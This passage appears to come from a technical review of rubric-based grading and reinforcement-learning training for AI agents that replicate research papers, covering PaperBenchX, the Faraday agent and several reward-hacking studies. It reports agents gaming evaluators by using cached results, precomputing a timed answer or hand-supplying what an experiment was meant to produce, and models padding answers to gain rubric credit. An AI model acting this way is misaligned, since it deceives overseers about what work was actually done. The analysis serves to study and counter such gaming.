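*PaperBenchX*, UniPat AI's benchmark, addresses this more thoroughly. Its tasks use specialist software, such as simulators for antennas, light and molecules. When the agent has finished, the evaluator performs a clean replay: it deletes all the generated outputs, resets the machine, restores only the submitted package and runs its script without network access. It then freezes the new outputs and accepts nothing else as evidence. Automatic checks cover requirements such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades those that need scientific judgement.

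Each leaf requirement belongs to one of three stages. Modeling covers the physical system and its settings, Execution covers whether the simulation ran and converged, and Validation covers whether the processed results support the paper's claim. One task concerns a layered grating that strongly reflects particular wavelengths of light. One Modeling leaf checks that the structure the program actually simulated has the six specified layers. An Execution leaf requires genuine simulator runs with logs and raw data, and a Validation leaf tests whether the resonances and energy balance are correct.

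PaperBench also reruns submissions, but its Code Development leaves don't depend on the outcome. In PaperBenchX, even the Modeling leaves depend on evidence from the replay. A program that crashes immediately produces no evidence, so under these rules it should earn nothing, however good the code looks. If it crashes halfway, it loses only the marks that depend on the missing outputs. Requiring this evidence probably does more to stop agents from earning marks for unexecuted code than any change of weights could.

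A replay alone can miss invented numbers, so UniPat AI also requires the evaluator to trace each conclusion to raw outputs, and tests its graders on deliberately corrupted submissions. Some agents submitted work that failed these checks, for example by relying on cached results.

### Partial scores and full success

PaperBenchX reports a partial score (the average rubric score over all 93 tasks) and a full rate (the share of tasks scoring above 90%). These are the results for six of the ten agents, with the average for all ten.

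| Agent | Partial score | Full rate | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1 | 14.0 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2 | 12.9 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1 | 9.7 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5 | 7.5 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8 | 5.4 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 41.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8 | 7.5 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 37.1 |
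| Average of all ten | 49.3 | 8.6 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 42.9 |

(Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks, and its score on those comes from Opus 5.)

Agents did much better at setting up and running simulations than at obtaining results that supported the paper's claim. Of the 930 attempts, 304 scored at least 80% on both Modeling and Execution, but only 53 of those passed the 90% threshold. In a task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for Execution but 41.9% for Validation. Its simulations all ran, but one gave a coupling value of only 0.0474. On the same task, Kimi K3 had the highest Modeling score, but some of its output values were invalid.

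UniPat AI doesn't report how much weight each stage carries, but the method used earlier for PaperBench's code share gives a rough estimate. Applied to the averages for all ten agents, it puts Validation at about two thirds of the weight. Estimates from individual agents range from 54% to 78%, probably because the split differs between tasks. The safer conclusion is only that Validation carries more than half.

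This affects what the full rate means. If Validation carries 60% of the weight, an attempt with full marks for the other two stages still needs more than 83% on Validation to pass. If results carried only 14%, their average share of the leaves in PaperBench's rubrics, an attempt with perfect code and execution could pass with 29% of the results. A 90% threshold is therefore a demanding test of replication only when results carry a lot of weight, a weakness that PRBench's callback rate doesn't have.

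The two measures can also rank agents differently. GLM-5.3 fully reproduced seven papers and Qwen3.8-Max reproduced five, even though Qwen's partial score was six points higher. A difference of two papers could easily be due to chance.

### Weighting by importance or by difficulty

PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance to the paper. Liu, Pei and colleagues instead weighted tasks by difficulty. They proposed that researchers publish structured packages of claims, code, settings and failed attempts alongside or instead of papers. To test the idea, they wrote ten replication tasks for each of 15 papers from PaperBench and its extra material. One agent worked from the package and another from the ordinary paper and its code.

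Easy tasks count once, medium tasks twice and hard tasks three times. Easy tasks include installing the software and creating the model, while hard ones include training and comparing methods. The judge gives each requirement full, half or no credit, and the final score is

score = sum of (marks earned × difficulty weight) / sum of (marks available × difficulty weight)

| Source material | Easy | Medium | Hard | Weighted score |
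|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured package | 85.1% | 68.5% | 54.5% | 64.4% |
| Paper and code | 80.2% | 62.9% | 46.0% | 57.4% |

A plain average of the three levels would give 69.4% and 63.0%, so the difficulty weights lowered both scores by five or six points but widened the gap between them by less than one point. The weights mattered more on one paper, about adapting models at test time, where a plain average would put the ordinary paper three points ahead but the weighted scores are practically equal.

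Liu, Pei and colleagues chose these weights partly because most agents complete the easy tasks, which makes those tasks less useful for comparing agents, and partly because they expected structured information to help most on the hard tasks. The second reason calls for some caution, because the weights favour the tasks on which they expected their own proposal to do best. Here the effect was too small to change the conclusion.

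Weighting by importance is the natural choice for measuring how much of a paper an agent has replicated. Weighting by difficulty is better for telling capable agents apart, but the weights will go out of date as agents improve. In training, difficulty weights would also discourage an agent from collecting marks for routine set-up work, but they could lead it to spend its time on a hard side experiment and leave the paper's main claim untested.

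### When weights reverse a ranking

If one agent is better than another at every part of a task, no choice of weights can reverse their order. GPT-5.3-Codex with the Codex program leads on all four parts of PRBench, so it would come first whatever the weights. The order of the bottom three agents is much less certain. DeepSeek leads Minimax and GLM-5 overall, but the order is reversed on data alone, and the overall scores are so close that chance could explain either order.

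Starace and colleagues' scores by leaf type provide a clearer example. With BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better code than o1, but more of o1's experiments ran. Applying different weights to their average scores on the three types of leaf gives the following totals:

| Code / execution / results weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 / 30 / 15 | 20.1% | 12.4% |
| 30 / 10 / 60 | 11.2% | 6.4% |
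| 20 / 80 / 0 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 / 90 / 0 | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

When results carry no weight, the two agents tie at the point where

35.4c + 1.8(1 − c) = 19.5c + 5.7(1 − c)

Here c is code's share of the weight, and the other numbers are the code and execution scores, with Claude's on the left and o1's on the right. The solution is c = 0.197, so o1 leads when code carries less than about 20% of the weight. The differences between the models' scores on code and on execution are both several times their standard errors, so the reversal isn't just noise.

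Moving weight to results doesn't put o1 ahead of Claude, because Claude also has a tiny lead on results. Weight on execution favours o1, but execution would need more than 80% of the total weight to reverse the ranking, and few people would choose that. If a benchmark publishes its scores by part, readers can apply their own weights.

### What weights do in GRPO

Nobody can reweight a training run afterwards in this way, because the agent has already learned from the original weights. How much those weights affect what the agent learns depends on the other attempts in the group. The following example is our own derivation, not a published result.

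Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a paper, and their code scores are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The result either matches (1) or doesn't (0), and the reward is

reward = (1 − w) × code score + w × result

where w is the weight on the result. If no attempt matches the result, each reward is simply the code score multiplied by (1 − w). The group's mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so it cancels when GRPO calculates the advantages. They run from −1.63 for the attempt with the worst code to +1.63 for the one with the best, and they are the same at a result weight of 10%, 60% or 99%. Training pushes the agent towards better-looking code just as hard in each case. Only at 100% does the push disappear, because then every reward is zero.

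*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for models trained on a main reward and an easier secondary one. When no output in the group earns the main reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on the secondary reward, however small it was. In variants of GRPO that skip this division, a higher result weight would weaken the push towards better code without changing its direction.

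Now suppose one of the two attempts with a code score of 0.4 matches the result. The weight suddenly matters a great deal:

| Weight on result | Advantage of the attempt that matched | Advantage of the attempt with the best code |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.02 | +1.60 |
| 14% | +0.36 | +1.53 |
| 30% | +1.76 | +0.94 |
| 60% | +2.56 | +0.03 |

At 10%, the only attempt that replicated the result is slightly below average, so training makes it a little less likely. Its code score is 0.1 below the group's average, which costs it 0.1 × (1 − w). Matching the result gains it w, but also raises the average by w/8, for a net gain of 0.875w. It breaks even when

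0.875w = 0.1 × (1 − w)

which gives a weight of about 10.3%. It doesn't overtake the attempt with the best code until the weight passes 23%. These thresholds depend on the numbers in the example. If the matching attempt had even worse code relative to the group, the result would need more weight to compensate.

A heavy weight on results helps an agent keep matching results once it has started to, but it doesn't help the agent get its first match. While matches are rare, most groups contain none, and raising the weight from 10% to 60% changes nothing in those groups. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO has a related bias towards the parts of a reward that vary most. Early in training, code scores are likely to vary in nearly every group and results scores in very few, so code could dominate what the agent learns even when it carries less than half the weight.

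### Experiments that change only the weights

As far as we know, nobody has published an experiment that changes only a rubric's weights on machine-learning replication tasks and measures the effect on the trained agent's behavior. The closest evidence comes from mathematics problems.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The weight on correctness stayed at 1, while the weight on length was set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, were too long. Training with GRPO and equal weights reduced this to 2.1%. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the figure by no more than 0.4 percentage points, and it clearly rose only at 0.25. The model therefore learned the easy requirement,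 length, almost completely at three of the four weights.

A secondary reward's weight can be safe for one model and task but fail on another. Li, Woo and colleagues tried a secondary reward that conflicted with the main one. It rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. At every weight they tested, from 10% to 50%, Qwen3-1.7B eventually gave negative answers almost all the time. Its accuracy fell to 2% or 3%, compared with 31% when they rewarded only correctness. Smaller weights only delayed this. With the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 10% didn't cause this problem. But when the secondary reward was for brevity, the same model at the same weight ended up giving nine-token answers that were mostly wrong.

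Replication may be less vulnerable than the mathematics experiments, because an agent has to write the code to get the result, whereas in those experiments giving a negative answer usually prevents a correct one. An agent that learns to write better code should match results more often, at least if the marks for code reward code that works. If they reward code that only looks right to the judge, replication is more like the mathematics experiments.

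## Faraday: an agent trained on rubric scores for replication

Falck and colleagues at Inherent used rubric scores to train an agent, Faraday, to replicate papers. Inherent is a start-up whose founders came from DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*. Faraday is a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. It reads the paper, plans the experiments and decides what to do about the results, but it has to leave the programming to the coding agent Codex.

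### One figure in one hour

The training tasks come from Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure missing, along with that figure's caption. It has to rebuild the experiment, run it, draw the figure and write up what it did. The 242 tasks from machine-learning papers form the training set. Falck and colleagues kept the other 68 for testing; these come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as structural biology and weather forecasting.

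The agent has one hour of computing time on one-seventh of an H200, a data-centre GPU that several users can share. Many of the original experiments used far more computing power, so the agent often has to shrink them by using a smaller model, less training or fewer repeated runs. The instructions allow this if the write-up explains it, but warn of a penalty for shrinking an experiment that would have fitted within the limits. They forbid the agent to look up the original paper, use code written for it or fabricate the figure. Reproducing the claim and the overall trend matters more than matching individual data points.

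A Replica task is much narrower than replicating a whole PaperBench paper, but it leaves more to the agent's judgement. The agent has to find a version of the experiment that fits into the hour and still tests the claim. If it shrinks the experiment too far, the effect in the paper may disappear.

### A rubric for each figure

A language model writes a separate rubric for each task, also without seeing the missing figure. The rubric has a few broad dimensions that the judge marks from 0 to 1, instead of a tree of pass-or-fail requirements. For each dimension, it describes attempts that would deserve 0, 1 and usually 0.5.

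One rubric is for a 2002 paper on LSTMs, which are neural networks with a memory. The paper adds "peephole" connections, which give the parts that control the memory access to its contents. The missing figure shows how much training a network needs to learn the time between signals. According to the rubric, the figure should compare networks with and without peepholes.

| Dimension | What earns full marks in this example |
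|---|---|
| Visual match | Labelled curves for both networks, showing the training needed at each minimum interval |
| Support for the claim | The peephole network needs much less training at several intervals |
| Faithful implementation | The agent builds both networks as the paper describes and trains them on the same timing task |
| Experimental depth | The agent notices problems in early runs, fixes them, then tests more intervals with repeated runs |
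| Integrity | The agent doesn't cheat |

The final score is the average of the five marks. With equal weights, each dimension is worth 20%.

An attempt can get full marks for supporting the claim without reproducing the paper's result, so a high mark is not proof that the paper's finding held up. In the LSTM rubric, if the results differ because the agent had to shrink the experiment, it can still earn a 1 by showing the comparison and clearly stating the caveat. This rule is sensible when the agent has only an hour, because an agent that gets nothing for an honest failure has more reason to fake a success.

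The judge is GPT-5.5, running in Codex inside the agent's container, where it can inspect and rerun the code. It considers the whole history of the attempt as well as the final figure. Unexecuted code therefore earns less credit than on PaperBench. Code that looked perfect but never produced a figure would presumably get nothing for visual match, the claim or experimental depth, so it could score at most 40%. The judge could also detect broken code by running it.

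A zero for integrity would by itself take only 20% off the score, but an agent that the judge catches faking results would usually lose more. Invented curves also get a zero for the claim under the LSTM rubric, and a zero for experimental depth under the rubric for a paper on how language models learn facts.

### From the judge's marks to an update

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday with a modified version of GRPO. Training ran for 659 updates, each using ten tasks with eight attempts per task, for a total of about 52,700 attempts, or roughly 27 passes through the training tasks. PaperBench's o3-mini judge cost $66 per submission in 2025. At that price, grading every attempt once would have cost about $3.5 million, so a rubric with hundreds of separately graded leaves would have been hard to afford.

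Broad marks can be too generous, as PaperBench's judge was when it graded a whole replication at once. This matters less in GRPO than on a benchmark, because if the judge adds 0.2 to every attempt in a group, the group's average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. Errors that favour some attempts over others do harm training, because they change the advantages.

Some of those errors are random, so the judge may give the same attempt a different score on a second grading. If two attempts are nearly equal, which one training reinforces then depends on chance. For the last 169 updates, Falck and colleagues had the judge grade every attempt three times and used the average. If the random errors are independent, averaging cuts their variance to a third.

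To measure how much the rubrics themselves reduce noise, they also gave the same judge model one general prompt for all tasks. With the general prompt, the judge needed eight gradings per attempt to get noise as low relative to the differences between attempts as it did with three rubric gradings. Relative to those differences, a single rubric grading therefore has about 3/8 the noise variance of a single general grading.

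Extra gradings don't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of bias as a separate part of the score from random noise. A less noisy judge can make a bias easier for the agent to learn, because the bias is clearer in the reward.

### Credit for individual turns

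Ordinary GRPO can't separate the good decisions in an attempt from the bad ones, so Falck and colleagues also had the judge weight each turn by how much it contributed. A turn is one step of Faraday's work, such as giving Codex an instruction. For each turn, training multiplies the attempt's advantage by that turn's weight.

The weights u₁, u₂ and so on are scaled so that

u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … = n₁ + n₂ + …

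where n is the number of tokens in each turn. The average weight per token is therefore 1, and the overall size of the update doesn't change.

Suppose an attempt has three turns of 200, 600 and 200 tokens, and the judge rates the first turn as three times as important per token as each of the others. The scaled weights are 2.14, 0.71 and 0.71. If the attempt's advantage is +1, each token in the first turn gets a weighted advantage of +2.14 and every other token gets +0.71.

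The weights change the size of each turn's update but not its direction. A good decision in a below-average attempt still becomes less likely, though only slightly if the judge gives it a low weight. The method therefore depends on the judge giving most of the weight to the turns that caused the failure, rather than to whichever turns were most important.

The judge gave more credit to turns early or midway through an attempt, and to turns where Faraday delegated work to Codex. This is plausible, since most of the important choices about an experiment come before the final write-up.

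### What the ablations tested

Falck and colleagues report two ablations. In the first, they continued training a late version of Faraday without turn-level credit. The average reward collapsed after about 50 updates, whereas it kept rising in the version with turn-level credit. But Faraday had already completed 490 updates with uniform credit, so turn-level credit isn't always necessary. It may matter more late in training, or with the longer tasks Faraday was training on by then.

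In the second, they trained the same base model to write its own code, without Codex. It scored worse than Faraday after the same number of updates, even though it had an hour per task and Faraday had 30 minutes at that stage. Its training collapsed after about 300 updates.

Neither ablation changed the rubric, so we don't know whether Faraday would have learned less from the general judge, or behaved differently if support for the claim had carried 60% of the score instead of 20%. The noise comparison suggests that the rubrics made training easier, but a direct test would require training a second agent.

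### What Faraday learned

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent made eight attempts at each task with the same time and GPU, and the rubric judge graded every attempt. Faraday had the highest average score on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time.

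The 60% is the more informative figure because the papers and fields in the science set were new to Faraday, which had practised on each of the machine-learning tasks more than 200 times.

Faraday also used GPT-5.5 as its programmer in these tests, so the comparison with Codex partly measures the value of adding a manager to the same coding agent. But adding a manager doesn't alone explain the gain, because before training, Qwen did worse in this role than any of the other agents did.

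Revising Codex's prompt didn't close the gap either. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the prompt 24 times, using its earlier attempts and the judge's feedback. The final version has detailed advice on what loses marks, including a complaint that agents often submit with more than 40 minutes left, but Codex's score hardly changed. This is some evidence that Faraday did more than learn a few simple preferences of the judge, since Claude could have written those into the prompt. Faraday may still have learned preferences that are hard to put into words or hard to satisfy on request.

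On the training tasks, Faraday outscored Claude on experimental depth, support for the claim and visual match, and equalled it on the other two dimensions, integrity and faithful implementation.

That makes some of the paper's examples surprising. One figure comes from work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own code and keeps the improved versions. It shows whether the improvements carry over to other models and programming languages. To replicate it, Faraday ran the search and transferred the best agent it found, while a baseline agent skipped the search and wrote in an agent that the search was supposed to discover.

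Another figure tests whether the skills learned by Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, help with new crafting tasks. Faraday had its agent learn the skills first, but Claude supplied a ready-made library that already contained solutions to the new tasks. In both cases, the baseline supplied by hand what the experiment was meant to produce.

A third case involved another figure from the 2002 LSTM paper. After training failed, Faraday's own programmer tried to set up a network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

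These are serious faults in the baselines, and Faraday avoided them. But Falck and colleagues looked for examples among the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest. Faraday's average scores for integrity and faithful implementation were about the same as Claude's, so the examples are probably not typical of the difference between the two.

Faraday also did well outside the normal tasks, though the evidence is thinner. With up to eight hours and eight much larger GPUs, it beat Claude on five of eight full-scale replications. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five of the eight more than a third of the time. On 20 altered tasks, which changed either the data or the claim in a published figure, the judge preferred Faraday to Codex 19 times. Falck and colleagues had not checked the judge against people on either kind of task.

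### Whether people agree with the judge

The main results come from the same kind of judge that trained Faraday. If the judge has a bias, Faraday has had about 52,700 attempts from which to learn it, while Claude and GPT-5.5 have had none. The held-out tasks don't solve this problem, because a habit learned from the judge's bias could carry over to new papers. The comparisons with human experts are therefore important.

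In the first of two studies, 19 people produced 76 rankings. Each ranking covered six attempts at one task: four from different periods of Faraday's training, one from Claude and one from Codex. The participants did not know which agent had made which attempt.

Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of attempts in two rankings:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

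A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, graded twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| General judge, graded twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
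| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| General judge and a person | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric judge was much more consistent than the general one, but its judgments were only slightly closer to people's. On the pairs that the two judges clearly ordered differently, people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

The 0.19 probably understates how well the rubric judge does in general. The study used ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly, because those best show which judge is closer to people. When the judges order a pair differently, at least one of them must disagree with any given person, so choosing such tasks lowers the judges' average agreement with people.

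A perfect judge could score higher than the 0.30 between people, so 0.19 is less good than it looks beside that figure. Suppose people share an underlying opinion about each pair and each person departs from it at random. The tau between two people is then the square of the tau between one person and the shared opinion, which would be √0.30, or about 0.55. A judge that always matched the shared opinion would score 0.55 against a single person. Under the same assumptions, the rubric judge's tau with the shared opinion would be 0.19 / 0.55, or about 0.35. It would put about 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 77% for a typical person. This rough estimate suggests that the judge was noticeably worse than one expert on these difficult tasks.

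The second study tested whether experts agreed with the judge when it scored Faraday well above the other agents. Falck and colleagues selected cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both Claude and Codex, and 11 people ranked the three attempts. Faraday came first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with the one-third expected from random ordering.

This is good evidence that many of Faraday's large wins were real. But people preferred at least one of the other agents in 12 of the 41 rankings, so the judge can be wrong even when the difference in its scores is large. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from this study which agent would win on ordinary tasks. A similar study on a random sample of the held-out tasks would be much more informative.

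The attempts ranked in the first study come from as early as update 143 and as late as update 635. If the judge's scores rose over that period but people didn't prefer the later attempts, it would suggest that Faraday was learning to raise its scores without doing better work. Falck and colleagues used the rankings to compare the two judges, not to test this.

They also asked authors of four of the papers for feedback on one replication each. The authors praised some of the implementations and a "clever toy task design", but criticised an experiment that was probably too easy, a poor write-up and needlessly complicated code. Their comments don't compare Faraday with Claude or Codex. Kirgis and colleagues had researchers review agents' answers to the researchers' own questions, and this approach could be adapted to include such a comparison.

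### Judging attempts in hindsight

Falck and colleagues suggest that training on open-ended tasks may give agents less incentive to hack the reward. An automatic test fixes its measure of success in advance, which gives the agent a stationary target to exploit. A judge that reviews the whole attempt afterward can respond to whatever the agent did, so they describe it as a moving target. They observed that Faraday tended to do the experiment as intended instead of just producing a figure that looked right. But they say it is not yet known whether this kind of training can reduce reward hacking at scale.

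The argument is plausible for tricks that are obvious to anyone reading the attempt. When Gemini stored the answer to the SHA-256 task before the timer started, the timer could only show that the program ran fast. A judge reading the code could have noticed that the program no longer did the calculation.

However, the target moves less than the phrase suggests. The rubric is written before the attempt, and the reported changes between training stages don't include a new judge model or new rubrics. If the judge tends to miss a kind of shortcut, it will probably keep missing it, and GRPO will reinforce attempts that use it. Hindsight lets the judge notice tricks that nobody predicted, but only if it can recognise them.

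*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a judge that changes during training. In one experiment, a model learned to write abstracts for grant proposals while the judge learned to tell them from real ones. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, apparently because the model found features that fooled it and the judge then adapted. The judge also trained on old abstracts so that it could still detect earlier tricks. Five other language models checked the results. A replication judge could be trained the same way, but it would need good replications to learn from.

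Faraday's lead over Claude and GPT-5.5 can't show whether hindsight judging reduces reward hacking, because the agents differ in too many other ways, including their instructions. All were told not to make up the figure, but Faraday's system prompt also included a warning that hard-coded or simulated results would score zero. The baselines used the standard Claude Code and Codex prompts, so the extra warning could explain some of the difference in the examples.

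A better test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with an automatic score and one with a judge that reads the whole attempt. Training a third copy with a judge that sees only the final figure would show how much the hindsight itself contributes. Researchers could then give all three agents new tasks with tempting shortcuts.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) already provides tasks of this kind. It plants optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and two judges decide whether each improvement is genuine, partly from scores on hidden data. Among runs in which the agent engaged with the task, seven agents hacked the reward at rates from 47% to 77%. Rates this high should make a substantial improvement from hindsight judging easy to detect.

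The final evaluation should also use different rubrics and a different judge from training. Chen and colleagues warn against writing rubrics once and applying them to every model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that, in its experiments on scientific writing, the first rubrics a model wrote gave higher scores to a model's text than to human experts' text. The experts' text scored higher only after several rounds of adjusting the rubric-writing instructions against human examples. Replica could be checked the same way if experts replicated some of the figures and the judge graded their attempts alongside Faraday's.

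The altered tasks could also test the agents' honesty. In half of them, Falck and colleagues had a model change the claim, usually by reversing it. For example, one original figure shows that a correction step in Adam, a common training method, prevents instability at some settings, and the altered task asks for a figure showing that the step is unnecessary. If the original finding is right, an honest agent that tests those settings should fail to support the new claim and say so. An agent that has learned to produce what the judge rewards might instead choose settings that hide the instability. Comparing how often Faraday, Codex and the untrained Qwen report the contradiction would test this more directly than the average score, on which Faraday won 19 of the 20 tasks.

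## Training on rubrics in other fields: when scores and quality part

Most controlled experiments on training against rubrics use medical, scientific or general questions. The model answers each question in a single piece of text, which a judge reads and grades without running code. The findings apply most directly to replication requirements that a judge also grades by reading, such as PaperBench's Code Development leaves. They may not carry over to Execution and Result Match leaves, because adding a sentence to an answer is much easier than producing the right output in a fresh run. A judge that can run code, like Faraday's, may also catch mistakes that a reader would miss.

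*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. A language model writes a list of weighted criteria for each question, a judge marks answers against the list, and GRPO uses the score as the reward. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, a model trained with the best version of this method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric.

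### Separating bad judging from an incomplete rubric

A rising rubric score can mislead because the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. To tell these two causes apart, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, for another.

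A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, then graded the answers. If the training judge passes a criterion that the panel rejects, the problem is the judging. The problem is the rubric if the panel's preference between two answers reverses when it uses the rubric.

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also showed a similar rise under the weak judge.

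Part of the rise could come from the model running out of real improvements, which would make mistakes a larger share of the new credits. But with the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score also fell late in training. It rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then dropped to 27.7%, still above where it started. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6%.

The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as the strong training judge did, with F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81 against 0.80, so when the panel and the strong judge disagree, it isn't obvious which is right.

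The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the judge passed a criterion with several parts although the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the specific one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Passing partly met criteria is a particular concern for replication, where a single leaf may require runs on every combination of model, dataset and training set-up.

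Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a warning sign that takes fewer resources than a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose, and stopped narrowing at about the time those scores peaked. The weak judge's score kept rising until near the end, so it was no use as a warning.

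The test also showed how much seeing the criteria raises scores. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave the untrained model 75% when the model could read the rubric. Without the rubric, the model never scored above 38%, even with training. This supports PaperBench's decision to hide its rubrics from agents, at least for requirements that an agent can satisfy by including the right content.

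### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
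| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors and other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

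PaperBench has a similar imbalance. A Code Development leaf gives credit when particular code is present, and the scoring rule has no negative marks, so an agent usually loses nothing by adding code that doesn't work. Result Match leaves are harder to satisfy this way, because extra material doesn't make an output agree with the paper.

The ratings without a rubric probably overstate the loss of accuracy. The judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The trained model made more false claims because it made more claims in total. The proportion of false claims was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria an answer met. People might also have preferred some of the longer answers, but the comparison used only models as judges.

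On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 instead of 1.02. This may be because the answers grew less on HealthBench, by a factor of 1.7. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those can't explain these ratings, because the model hadn't trained on them and the judges didn't see them.

### Credit for content that isn't there

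In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) measured an extreme form of bad judging they call vacuous credit, in which a judge passes a criterion although the required information or action is completely missing. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still passes the criterion.

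Fan and Yoon tested how much the judges relied on the required content, using 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer, one with everything the criterion required removed and one with only generic statements removed. The judges then graded both versions.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
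|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

These figures show that the judges often gave credit to answers that lacked the required content. They don't mean that 70% or 80% of all credit in training was vacuous, since most answers may have contained that content before the edits. The exact rates also depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 removed it. The same test would suit replication judges well. Researchers could delete the function that a leaf requires and check whether the leaf still passes.

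One vacuous award can cause GRPO to make an answer more likely when it should make it less likely. Suppose an answer scores 0.55 in a group of four with an average of 0.50, and 0.10 of its score is vacuous. GRPO makes the answer more likely because it scores above the average. Without the vacuous credit, the answer would score 0.45 and the average would be 0.475, so GRPO would make it less likely.

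Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give each criterion three marks between 0 and 1 and count only the lowest:

criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the evidence backs it. An answer that gives the wrong sample size gets credit for coverage but fails the criterion. The full method also clarifies badly worded criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails. A separate small model tries to answer factual questions using only the trained model's answer.

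Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hardest part of HealthBench. But other GRPO variants that left the rubric unchanged came within two points of the method on PubMedQA for all three models. On HealthBench, removing the coverage and support checks reduced one model's gain from 2.5 points to 1.3, so the checks seem useful but explain only part of the improvement. Each result comes from a single training run.

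### Hiding some of the criteria

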